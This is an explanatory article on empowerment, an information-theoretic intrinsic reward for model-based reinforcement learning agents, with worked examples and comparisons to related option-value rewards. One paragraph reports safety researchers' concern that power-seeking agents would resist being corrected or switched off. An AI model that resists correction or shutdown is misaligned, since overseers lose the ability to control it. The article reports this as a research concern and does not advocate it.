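# Empowerment as an Intrinsic Objective in Model-Based Agents

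## Model-based agents and rewards that come from no task

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine its future. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a guess about what living things pursue when they have no particular task. Since then, some researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, have built it into artificial agents. They hope these agents will explore well and avoid dead ends. Many of the agents are model-based, meaning they learn to predict what their actions will do and use those predictions to decide how to act.

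### States, actions and rewards

Most of reinforcement learning starts from a Markov decision process. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to what comes next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

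Suppose a robot collects empty cans and has three states, in which its battery is full, low or flat. With a full battery, searching brings in one can and leaves the battery low. With a low battery, the robot can recharge fully, which brings in no cans, or search again, which brings in one can but half the time runs the battery flat. The robot cannot recover from a flat battery. The reward is one point per can.

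The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor (or discount rate), a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a can collected ten steps from now is worth about a third of a can collected now. Starting from a low battery, a robot that always recharges before searching again has an expected return of about 4.7, against 1.8 for one that keeps searching. At γ = 0.5, recharging is worth 0.67 and searching 1.33, so the best policy is to keep searching, even though this runs the battery flat. The best policy also depends on the transition probabilities. *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning*, from the Wolfram Demonstrations Project, has a fuller version of the same example. At its basic settings, the optimal policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge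 when it is low, but changing a transition probability to 0.9 makes searching optimal in both states.

The robot acts cautiously only to avoid missing cans, so it stops being cautious if those cans are rare or distant enough.

### World models and two ways to use them

The calculations above were easy because the transition probabilities were known, but an agent in a new environment does not know them. It can learn a policy directly from experience, but this takes a lot of experience, and the robot would run out of battery many times while learning. Alternatively, it can learn a world model, which predicts what follows from a state and an action.

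*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a world model as an internal simulator. It uses "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what the agent simulates. For an agent that sees through a camera, the usual design has an encoder that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a recurrent state that carries forward information missing from the current image, and a dynamics model that gives probabilities for the next compressed state. The agent can then simulate rollouts with the compressed states, without generating every pixel.

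A model of the world's dynamics need not include any task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) presents this as an advantage, because a planner can keep the same dynamics and optimise a different reward without adapting the model. The planner can use any reward that the agent can compute from predicted states, including one unrelated to any task.

Agents can use a world model for background planning, which improves a policy ahead of time, and for decision-time planning, which happens when the agent has to act (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

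Dreamer, a family of agents that began with *Dream to Control* (2019), plans in the background. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents the third generation, which trains three neural networks at the same time. The world model learns from stored experience to predict the next compressed state, the reward and whether the episode continues. The actor, which is the policy, trains on 16-step rollouts that it generates with the world model, starting from situations the agent has actually encountered. The critic estimates the reward beyond the sixteenth step, which training would otherwise ignore. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. To act in its environment, the agent samples an action from the actor without looking ahead.

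This version handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Its successor, Dreamer 4, presented by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, collected diamonds without practising in the game, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from a fixed set of recordings and practised only inside its model. The researchers wanted to train agents this way because a partly trained robot is often unsafe to run in the physical world.

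A receding-horizon planner does its thinking on the spot. *AdaReP* (2026) sets out the standard loop:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Use the model to find the best sequence of actions over the next k steps.
3. Execute the first action of that sequence.
4. Discard the rest and start again from the new state.

In model predictive control, an agent plans several steps ahead, executes only the first, and then plans again. The can-collecting robot shows why replanning helps. Suppose the robot looks three steps ahead and ignores discounting. With a full battery, its best plan is to search three times (2.5 cans expected, against 2 if it recharges in the middle), but carrying out the whole plan would risk draining the battery. The robot executes only the first search. The battery is now low, and when the robot plans again, its best plan is to recharge first (2 cans expected, against 1.75). If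 it looked only two steps ahead at this point, it would search again (1.5 cans against 1) and eventually run out of charge. A receding-horizon planner doesn't account for what happens beyond its horizon unless something, such as a critic, estimates the value of the last state in the plan.

Searching at every step also takes a lot of computation, which current work tries to reduce. *AdaReP* counts world-model queries and compares several schedules, some of which execute more than one action before planning again. *LePlanner* (2026) replaces the search with a fixed number of learned refinements to an initial plan, though it still observes and replans after each block of actions. Dreamer does this computation during training instead. A planner can therefore start using a new reward at the next step, while Dreamer's actor has to learn it through practice.

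### Intrinsic reward

Every reward so far has come from a task for which somebody decided what counts, such as cans. An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own relation to its surroundings, without reference to success at a given task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) states the condition strictly, allowing the calculation to use only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment. The idea comes from psychology. Aubret and colleagues illustrate it with two students who do the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other for the grade.

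An engineer might want an intrinsic reward partly because task rewards are often sparse. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard test, the player moves between rooms and gets a reward only on finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent that starts out acting at random may never get one. If a reward takes 20 correct moves in a row with four choices each time, random play finds it about once in a trillion attempts, and until then the agent has nothing to learn from. Smaller rewards along the way would help, but Aubret and colleagues point out that writing these by hand takes expert knowledge and tends to produce unexpected results. For a navigation task, designing a good step-by-step reward requires knowing the shortest path to the goal, which is already the solution. An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from before it finds a task reward. It is not always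 necessary, since the third-generation Dreamer got its diamonds under sparse rewards with only a small bonus for keeping its choice of actions random.

The other motive was to avoid irreversible mistakes. Learning by trial and error assumes that the learner survives its errors. In *Empowerment*, one of their two 2005 papers, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argue that a single wrong action can kill an animal, and that populations are too small for animals to evolve to avoid such actions through deaths alone. An animal would benefit from a signal within its own lifetime that some situations are worse than others, well before the worst happens. Similarly, a reward that put a low value on the flat battery itself would give the can-collecting robot a reason to recharge before it had ever found a can.

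A single intrinsic reward need not serve both purposes, and the best-known kind, curiosity, probably doesn't. Curiosity rewards an agent for surprise or for learning something, which helps when task rewards are sparse, but it may also draw an agent toward a cliff it has never gone over. Empowerment has the opposite bias. In *Empowerment*, a review of the field's first years, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state that the measure is not designed to make an agent explore. It identifies preferred states once the agent knows the local dynamics, and it gives an agent with plenty of control in a place it barely understands no reason to look around. They regard it as a complement to curiosity. Because the definition of empowerment doesn't guarantee exploration, claims that it makes agents explore need experimental evidence.

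### Entropy and mutual information

Empowerment rests on two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and with the logarithm to base 2 the answer comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none.

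Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once you know Y. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin in the next room and calls out the result. If the friend is honest, the call gives you the whole bit. If the friend ignores the coin and calls heads or tails at random, you learn nothing, and the mutual information is zero. A friend who gets it wrong one time in ten leaves you with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the call is worth 0.53.

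For an agent, the action takes the place of the coin, and what the agent senses afterwards takes the place of the call. The mutual information between them measures how much of the agent's choice shows up in its future. Belikov describes an agent in the middle of a small grid with four moves, each leading to a different cell. If it picks among them with equal probability, the mutual information is two bits. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result scores zero. The robot with a flat battery also scores zero, because the battery stays flat whatever it tries.

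With a low battery, though, the robot still scores one bit if it chooses evenly between searching and recharging, just as it does with a full battery, because in both states the battery level one step later shows which action it took. The one-step measure therefore doesn't show that the robot is close to a state where the score is zero. The robot has to use its world model to predict that searching now may put it in a state where its actions make no difference.

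### Where empowerment came from

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) because designers had to write a new utility function for each system and task. Living things have homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature within bounds, but those variables depend on the kind of organism. The three researchers wanted a measure that an agent could work out from its immediate circumstances and that would apply to any creature or machine.

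The idea of empowerment came from noticing that several familiar goods give an agent more options. Sugar around a bacterium gives it time to move somewhere better, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Players of the board game Othello had found that mobility, the number of moves open to a player, is a good guide to who is better off. Counting actions is too crude because different actions can lead to the same result, so empowerment instead measures the most information that an agent's actions could convey to its own sensors. Its originators summarized the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Death needs no special rule, because if all actions have the same effect once a predator has eaten the agent, its empowerment is zero.

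Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, applied empowerment to a classic control problem, a pole hinged to a moving cart. They specified the physics, the sensors and the available forces, but left out the usual goal of keeping the pole upright. They suggested that such a measure might also guide behaviour in nature where evolution has not yet supplied a more specific drive.

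The biological argument is only suggestive. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and note that most people would say yes without having a bottle in mind. They think this shows that people value being prepared. They treat empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for the chance of surviving and reproducing, so the argument fails if either proxy is poor. They concede that the evidence so far settles none of their hypotheses. One of these is that empowerment could give artificial agents a motive that does not come from a task, which could be true even if organisms do not maximise empowerment.

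Empowerment draws safety researchers' attention because it resembles a behaviour they already warn about. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that someone who doesn't know what to do should "choose actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control". Many people who worry about advanced AI expect capable agents to adopt much the same rule without being told to, because power and money help with almost any goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence). They fear that such agents would resist being corrected or switched off. An empowerment reward directly trains an agent to seek empowerment. How worrying this is depends largely on whether empowerment, as exactly defined, is the kind of power these people have in mind.

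## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can decide

Mutual information depends partly on how an agent chooses its actions. When the can-collecting robot's battery is low, the mutual information is one bit if the robot picks evenly between searching and recharging, but zero if it always recharges, because an action that never varies conveys no information. The robot's situation is the same either way. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure the situation, so they disregarded the agent's actual behaviour, as if they had removed its controller and kept only the "empty shell" of its body. They then used the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could achieve.

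### The definition

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. A channel takes an input and returns an output, perhaps with errors, and its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. For empowerment, the input is a sequence of n actions and the output is the state that follows the last one. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

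Eₙ(s) = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ = s),

where Aⁿ stands for the n actions starting at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the state n steps later (or the agent's sensor reading, if it cannot sense the whole state), and the maximum is over p(aⁿ), the probabilities of the possible sequences. With two actions and three steps there are eight sequences, and the maximum covers every way of dividing probability among them. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, still give this as the formal definition.

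The best p(aⁿ) is hypothetical, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) stress in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that it differs from the distribution of actions an empowerment-driven agent takes. Such an agent usually calculates the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest value. It may never carry out any of the action sequences it considered.

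The definition also requires that actions cause outcomes, not just correlate with them. People who carry umbrellas get rained on more often than people who don't, but carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. Klyubin and colleagues therefore suppose that a random source picks the actions independently of everything else in the world. If the later state correlates with those actions, the actions must have affected it. An agent with a world model can do this in simulation by setting the action itself, as long as the model has learned the effects of actions and not just what tends to accompany them.

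### Counting states, and subtracting noise

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A;S) also equals H(S) − H(S|A). H(S) measures how varied the outcomes are, and H(S|A) measures the variation the agent does not control, because it remains even when the action is known.

For the agent on the grid whose four moves lead to four different cells, H(S|A) is zero, so one-step empowerment is the full 2 bits. If there are two actions whose outcomes swap with probability 0.1, empowerment is 0.531 bits, as with the friend who miscalls one toss in ten. If the world moves to one of 16 states at random whatever the agent does, H(S) and H(S|A) are both 4 bits, so empowerment is 0 bits despite the variety of outcomes.

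In a deterministic world the second term is always zero, and the agent only has to maximise H(S). It can do so by picking one sequence for each state it can reach and giving these sequences equal probability. As Salge and colleagues show, empowerment is then

Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of states reachable in n steps).

In the first empowerment paper, an agent in a 10 × 10 grid maze could move in four directions or stay still. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but most end in the same cell as another sequence. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells.

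### Finding the maximum by hand

When actions have noisy outcomes, choosing them equally often does not always maximize the information they carry about the resulting state. For example, suppose action a always leads to state 1, while action b leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The agent maximizes this information by choosing b less than half the time.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for computing channel capacity, finds the answer by repeated correction. For each action it computes

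d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)],

where the sum is over states and p(s) is the overall probability of each state under the current mixture of actions. This number, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the results of one action stand out from the average result. The algorithm then multiplies the probability of each action by 2 to the power of its d, rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, and repeats.

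If the agent chooses actions a and b with equal probability, state 1 has probability 0.75 and state 2 has probability 0.25. Then d is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 for a and ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208 for b. The mutual information is their average, 0.311 bits. Multiplying the probabilities of a and b by 2^0.415 = 1.333 and 2^0.208 = 1.155, respectively, and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers p(b) from 0.5 to 1.155/2.488, or about 0.464.

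| Updates so far | p(b) | d(a) | d(b) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The agent should choose b somewhat less often than a because b's results are less reliable, but if it never chose b it would have no influence at all. At the limit the two values of d are equal, so shifting probability from one action to the other no longer helps. The larger d in any row is also an upper bound on the empowerment. Before the first update, empowerment was already known to lie between 0.311 and 0.415 bits.

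This is easy for two actions, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences.

### Horizon, sensors and actions

Calculating an agent's empowerment requires first choosing how far ahead to look, what the agent senses and which actions it has. These choices can change which states score highest.

Empowerment over a short horizon doesn't reflect more distant constraints. Over one step, an agent in a small cell whose walls are just out of reach scores the same as one in an open field. A very long horizon can be just as uninformative. If the agent can reach any of a maze's 100 cells from any other within the horizon, every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful being has nothing to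 gain by moving.

Being close to disaster doesn't by itself lower a state's empowerment, as the can-collecting robot shows. Full and low batteries have equal empowerment over one step, but over two steps the full battery has 1.17 bits and the low one has 1.31. From either state, the robot can guarantee ending full or low. Searching twice instead leaves the battery flat half the time from full and three quarters of the time from low. Empowerment counts a flat battery as one more outcome the robot can bring about, and the robot can do so more reliably from the low state.

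The robot still avoids running flat because it chooses the action that leads to the highest average empowerment in the next state. With a low battery, recharging leads to a state with an empowerment of 1.17 bits. Searching leads half the time to a state with 1.31 bits and half the time to one with zero, an average of about 0.65, so the robot recharges. With a full battery, it searches, because the low-battery state has higher empowerment. The robot would keep moving between the two states forever, which is also a good way to collect cans.

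Empowerment includes only effects that the agent can perceive. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle and an agent that looks five steps ahead. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, cells near the box have higher empowerment, because two paths to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, every cell has the same empowerment. If the box can't move, cells near it have lower empowerment because it blocks the agent's way, whether or not the agent can sense it.

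Better sensors can make empowerment less useful for steering, though. If the agent could sense a record of its own past actions, it could tell all 3,125 five-step sequences apart, and every cell would score 11.6 bits, even a dead end. In a continuous world without noise, an agent with perfect sensors can have infinite empowerment, since it may be able to reach infinitely many distinguishable states. The measure then needs noise or a limit on how finely the agent can sense.

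Empowerment also depends on what an agent knows about where it is. Suppose a lever turns a lamp on in one room and off in another, and the agent can't tell which room it is in. Averaged over the two rooms, pulling the lever doesn't change the chance that the lamp will be on, so empowerment is zero, but within each room it is one bit. Klyubin and colleagues prove that knowing more about the context never lowers average empowerment.

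Removing actions can never raise an agent's empowerment. An agent with four distinct moves that loses one drops from 2 bits to 1.58, while losing one of two identical moves changes nothing. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extends this from actions to policies, which are ways of choosing actions. A robot that loses memory or computing power can carry out fewer policies, so its empowerment cannot increase.

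### Fixed plans and plans that respond

The n-step definition is open-loop, meaning the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a machine sets a switch up or down at random, and a robot then has one chance to flip it. If the robot decides before seeing the switch, the final position is random whether or not it flips it, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. A robot that looks first can choose the final position, which gives it one bit of empowerment. A closed-loop definition accounts for this by letting later actions depend on what the agent senses along the way.

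In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, built a scenario in which feedback makes a big difference. On a grid they call the Windy Bridge, a three-step crossing with water on both sides joins a cramped area on the left to a large open area on the right. The wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and an agent that falls in the water can do nothing more.

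Open-loop empowerment falls as the agent approaches the middle of the bridge and rises again only on the far side. Most fixed action sequences end in the water, so the open area beyond the bridge adds little to the value. An agent that always moves toward higher open-loop empowerment therefore stays on the left. Closed-loop empowerment, which the three researchers call process empowerment, rises steadily all the way across because a policy that corrects for each gust usually reaches the far side. The two measures are equal without wind and differ more as the wind gets stronger.

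Process empowerment is

E(s₀) = max I(Sₜ₊₁; S₁, …, Sₜ, A₀, …, Aₜ | s₀),

with the maximum over policies that choose each action in light of earlier actions and observations. The researchers compute it with an extended form of Blahut–Arimoto that updates the policy for each time step in turn. But the formula includes the intermediate observations S₁ to Sₜ alongside the actions, so it also gives credit for things the agent merely watches. If the robot could see the random switch but not touch it, the middle observation would still predict the final one perfectly, and process empowerment would be one bit. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that noise enters their measure in this way. They describe a purer version without this flaw, but they don't yet have a comparable algorithm for it. Some of the extra empowerment on the bridge may therefore reflect watching the wind, although it is clear that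 feedback helps an agent stay out of the water.

An older proposal avoids the problem with the untouchable switch. Abel and colleagues trace it to a 2011 doctoral thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, who replaced mutual information with directed information:

I(A₁, …, Aₙ → O₁, …, Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n. Each term is what the actions so far reveal about the newest observation, beyond what earlier observations had already revealed. For the switch the robot can't touch, every term is zero.

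Abel and colleagues also use directed information to define an agent's plasticity, or responsiveness, as the information that flows the other way, from its observations to its actions. They prove that plasticity and empowerment can't both be maximal over the same stretch of time. To the extent that observations dictate an action, the agent isn't free to use it to make a difference of its own.

### Control an agent could have and control it uses

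All these maxima describe what an agent could do. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this potential empowerment and distinguish it from effective empowerment, the mutual information that a particular set of behaviours actually produces. In their example, a hiker who climbs to a mountain peak and stays there has high potential empowerment because there are many ways down. Setting off down one of several different trails produces effective empowerment. In the earlier example with two actions, the state's potential empowerment is 0.322 bits. An agent that chooses evenly has an effective empowerment of 0.311 bits, and one that always chooses b has zero.

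Ji and colleagues define both quantities with skills. A skill is a policy from a learned family, selected by a label z. The agent picks a label at the start and then follows that policy, which can respond to what happens. Effective empowerment is I(Z; S₊), the number of bits the label conveys about a later state S₊. Potential empowerment is the largest value any family of skills could achieve from the same starting point. These definitions allow feedback without counting chance outcomes as empowerment. For the switch the robot can flip, one skill could leave the switch up and another could leave it down, so the label would convey one bit about the final position. The label conveys zero bits about the switch the robot can only watch.

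They also replace the fixed horizon with a random one. At each step the process continues with probability γ, the discount factor, and otherwise stops. S₊ is the state where it stops. The agent takes one step on average with γ = 0.5, and 19 with γ = 0.95. The results differ slightly from those of the n-step formula because the process may stop before the agent moves. For example, four actions that lead to four distinct, permanent states give 2 bits of empowerment under the one-step formula, but 1.9 bits with a random horizon and γ = 0.95.

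The distinction matters in practice because current skill-learning methods maximise effective empowerment, usually from a fixed starting state. They teach an agent to do many different things from that state, but not to move to states where it could do more. A policy that maximises potential empowerment moves to such states, but may never use the options available there. Some skill-learning methods also choose uniformly from a finite list of skills. Ji and colleagues use the two-action example to show that this can fall short of the potential value, whereas a uniform choice over a continuous range of labels can always reach it.

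### Which states score high

Researchers noticed early on that states with high empowerment tend to be central. In the original maze, cells with high empowerment had a short average distance to all the others, even though the agent looked only five steps ahead. Later work found similar correlations in grids with a pushable box and in random networks. The correlation broke down when the box lay beyond the agent's horizon, and nobody had a general account of when it held.

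Ji and colleagues offer one that also covers noisy and continuous worlds. Each policy that starts from a state s produces a probability distribution over where the agent will be when the process stops. Collect all these distributions into a set P(s), and look for a single distribution q that keeps the largest divergence from it to any member of P(s) as small as possible. This smallest possible value is the radius of the set, and their first theorem states that it equals potential empowerment:

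E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p‖q),

where D is the KL divergence that Blahut–Arimoto uses. The two-action example already showed this in miniature. At the optimum the average outcome was state 1 with probability 0.8 and state 2 with probability 0.2, and both actions lay exactly 0.322 bits away from it. The theorem guarantees the same for any best set of skills, all of which lie at the same distance from the centre and at the outermost points of the set.

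A state therefore has high empowerment if the futures an agent can choose among from there are very different from one another. Ji and colleagues call such states central, but strictly speaking the theorem is about how spread out the futures are, and the centre in it is a distribution, not a place. Whether an empowered state also looks central on a map depends on the world.

Their second result, a lemma about hitting times, expresses the same quantity as time saved. Suppose an agent keeps restarting from s, runs one skill each time until the process stops, and counts the attempts until it stops in a particular state g. If N is that count,

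E(s) = max 𝔼[log₂ 𝔼N(g) − log₂ 𝔼N(g | z)],

where the first count is for an agent that draws a new skill at random on each attempt and the second is for one that sticks with skill z. With four skills that always end in four different places, the first agent needs four attempts on average and the second needs one, a saving of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The proof is short. Attempts are independent, so the expected count is one divided by the chance of success, and substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives the formula. It is the same quantity in another form, and since it counts attempts and not steps, it doesn't say how long a journey takes. For a variant in which the agent carries on from wherever the last skill left it, the researchers prove a similar result about a more realistic measure of travel time.

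The lemma suggests that doorways should score well, because someone standing in a doorway decides which room to end up in. Counting cells shows when this is true. Take two 5 × 5 rooms joined by a one-cell doorway in the middle of the shared wall, and an agent that can move in four directions or stay still. It can reach the following numbers of cells:

| Steps | From the centre of a room | From the doorway |
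|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 22 | 19 |
| 4 | 27 | 29 |
| 6 | 35 | 47 |

Over a short horizon, the doorway has lower empowerment than the centre of the room because walls on two sides limit where the agent can move. Its empowerment becomes higher only when the horizon is long enough for the agent to run out of new cells to reach within the room.

Ji and colleagues found the same pattern on 8 × 8 grids divided by a wall. When the opening was in the middle of the wall, empowerment there was high even at γ = 0.5. When the opening was in a corner, empowerment was highest in the middles of the two rooms at γ = 0.5, and highest at the opening only at γ = 0.95. A planner with a short horizon could therefore miss the positions that matter most for getting around.

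In another experiment, the agent started at the bottom of a hallway on a 5 × 5 grid. A key lay at the top, and without it the agent could not enter the areas on either side. The researchers gave the agent no task and used potential empowerment as its only reward, with γ = 0.99. The agent learned to pick up the key even though no task required it, and then returned to the middle square of the grid, which it had passed on the way up. With the key, it could reach far more places from that square than it could before.

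These experiments used tiny grids whose rules the researchers knew exactly, but they still had to approximate. To find candidate skills for the key experiment, they generated 1,000 random reward functions for each starting state and solved for the best behaviour under each one. They then found the best mixture of these skills with a Blahut–Arimoto-style optimisation. Random sampling can miss useful skills, so the values are lower bounds. The theorem holds for much larger worlds, and Ji and colleagues use it to study when empowered states also help an agent earn rewards that it learns about only later. They find that these states help in some settings but not in others.

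## Other rewards for keeping options open

Empowerment is one kind of option-value bonus, a reward term an agent gets for having many possible futures open to it. Researchers in physics, neuroscience and reinforcement learning have proposed several others and often describe them in nearly the same words. But their formulas can rank the same situations in opposite orders, mostly because they treat randomness differently.

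### Three rooms

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with three doors. The first leads to a noisy room with four buttons. Whichever button the agent presses, the room changes to one of 16 states at random. The second leads to a quiet room, where each of four buttons leads to a different state. The third leads to a dead end, where nothing the agent does has any effect. The agent already knows how every room works. It picks a door and takes one action inside. The values below are in bits.

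| Reward | Noisy room | Quiet room | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Entropy of the outcome, if the agent acts at random | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Entropy of the action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Entropy of the action, plus entropy of the outcome given the action | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Surprise at the outcome | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gained about how the room works | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows assume that the agent has only one available action in the dead end.

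### Causal entropic forcing

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, suggested that intelligent behaviour might arise from a force that pushes a system toward more varied futures. They consider every path the system could take from its present state x₀ over a time τ and calculate the entropy of those paths:

S(x₀) = −k Σ p(path | x₀) ln p(path | x₀),

where k is Boltzmann's constant and the sum becomes an integral for continuous motion. The force is F = T∇S. It points in the direction in which the entropy rises fastest, and T sets its strength.

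In their simulations, random kicks produced the variety, and the force gave more weight to kicks that led to more diverse paths. None of the systems had a task reward. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there. In a puzzle modelled on animal experiments, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside. In a second such puzzle, two discs pulled an object within reach by pushing down on two string handles together.

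The formula counts all variety, including variety the agent can't influence, so the noisy room scores 4 bits and the quiet room 2. Even those 2 bits depend on the agent pressing buttons at random. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force vanishes when the system and its environment are deterministic. Empowerment excludes variety the agent doesn't control, so the noisy room scores zero. The two ideas are still closely related. Kiefer (2025) notes in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that a version of empowerment in which the agent acts only at the first step corresponds to a controlled form of causal entropic forcing.

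Kappen (2013) raised a more basic objection in *Comment*. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the path began, so every state has the same path entropy and the force is zero. Kappen argues that the published examples have this kind of noise, and that elastically reflecting walls don't change the result. Variables hidden from the calculation might explain the two puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. The objection doesn't affect the three rooms, because their noise levels differ, but it leaves the best-known demonstrations without a clear explanation.

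### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reward an agent for actually taking varied paths. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the value of a state is

V(s) = 𝔼 Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)].

The first entropy measures how unpredictably the agent chooses its actions, and the second how unpredictably the world responds. The weight α is positive and β is zero or more. Most of their experiments use α = 1 and β = 0.

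With both weights at 1 and no discounting, the agent in the corridor chooses each door in proportion to the number of paths behind it. The noisy room has 64 paths (four actions times 16 outcomes), the quiet room has four and the dead end has one, so the agent enters the noisy room 93% of the time. With β = 0, only actions count, and it enters the noisy and quiet rooms 44% of the time each and the dead end 11%. If the agent kept acting in the room for many steps, it would almost never choose the dead end, because the paths behind the other doors would multiply with each step.

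A negative β penalises unpredictable outcomes, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest using one to approximate empowerment. With α = 1 and β = −1, the quiet room scores 2 bits, the dead end 0 and the noisy room −2. This ranks the quiet room first, as empowerment does, but it also ranks the noisy room below the dead end, where the agent has no options.

Entropy is a useful approximation to mutual information because it is easier to plan with. The entropy of a path equals the sum of the entropies of its steps, so an agent can calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Mutual information doesn't add up this way. If chance puts an agent in one of two states and it acts differently in each, its next action reveals which state it was in. In an example from Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, this makes the mutual information over the whole path one bit larger than the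 sum over its steps.

The researchers also tested how strongly noise attracts their agent. In one room of a simulated arena, every action moved it to a random neighbouring cell. Raising β increased the time it spent there. Raising γ made the agent more far-sighted and reduced that time, because it took into account that it couldn't reliably reach food from the noisy room. The need for food doesn't always overcome the attraction to noise. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) concede in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* that a gambler who followed the principle could play forever at a roulette table with enough possible bets.

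In another experiment, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly all the time with β = 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. However, the reward came from the pet's unpredictability, so replacing the pet with a random number generator would have produced the same behavior.

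The principle also gives agents a reason to stay alive, because a dead agent can only do nothing and earns no more entropy. This incentive depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the dead end had four useless buttons and the designer counted pressing each one as a separate action, an agent there would earn 2 bits per step, as much as in the quiet room with β = 0. Kiefer similarly argues that the apparent goals of these agents rest on a "survival instinct" implicit in how the designer divides the system into actions and states. Empowerment doesn't have this weakness, since actions with identical results count only once.

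### Occupancy and empowerment compared

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their principle with empowerment in two simulated environments. The first was an arena of four connected 5 × 5 rooms, each with food in one corner. Agents could move in eight directions or stay still, lost a unit of energy at every step, and died when it ran out. The empowerment agent calculated five-step empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and always moved to the next state with the highest value. It alternated between the middle of a room and the food, which it went to when its energy was low. The occupancy agent travelled through all four rooms.

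The second environment was a pole on a cart. An agent died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The empowerment agent looked three actions ahead, each lasting ten time steps. It kept the pole close to upright, an unstable position from which small forces can produce large and predictable changes. The occupancy agent kept swinging the pole from side to side, which the researchers call dancing.

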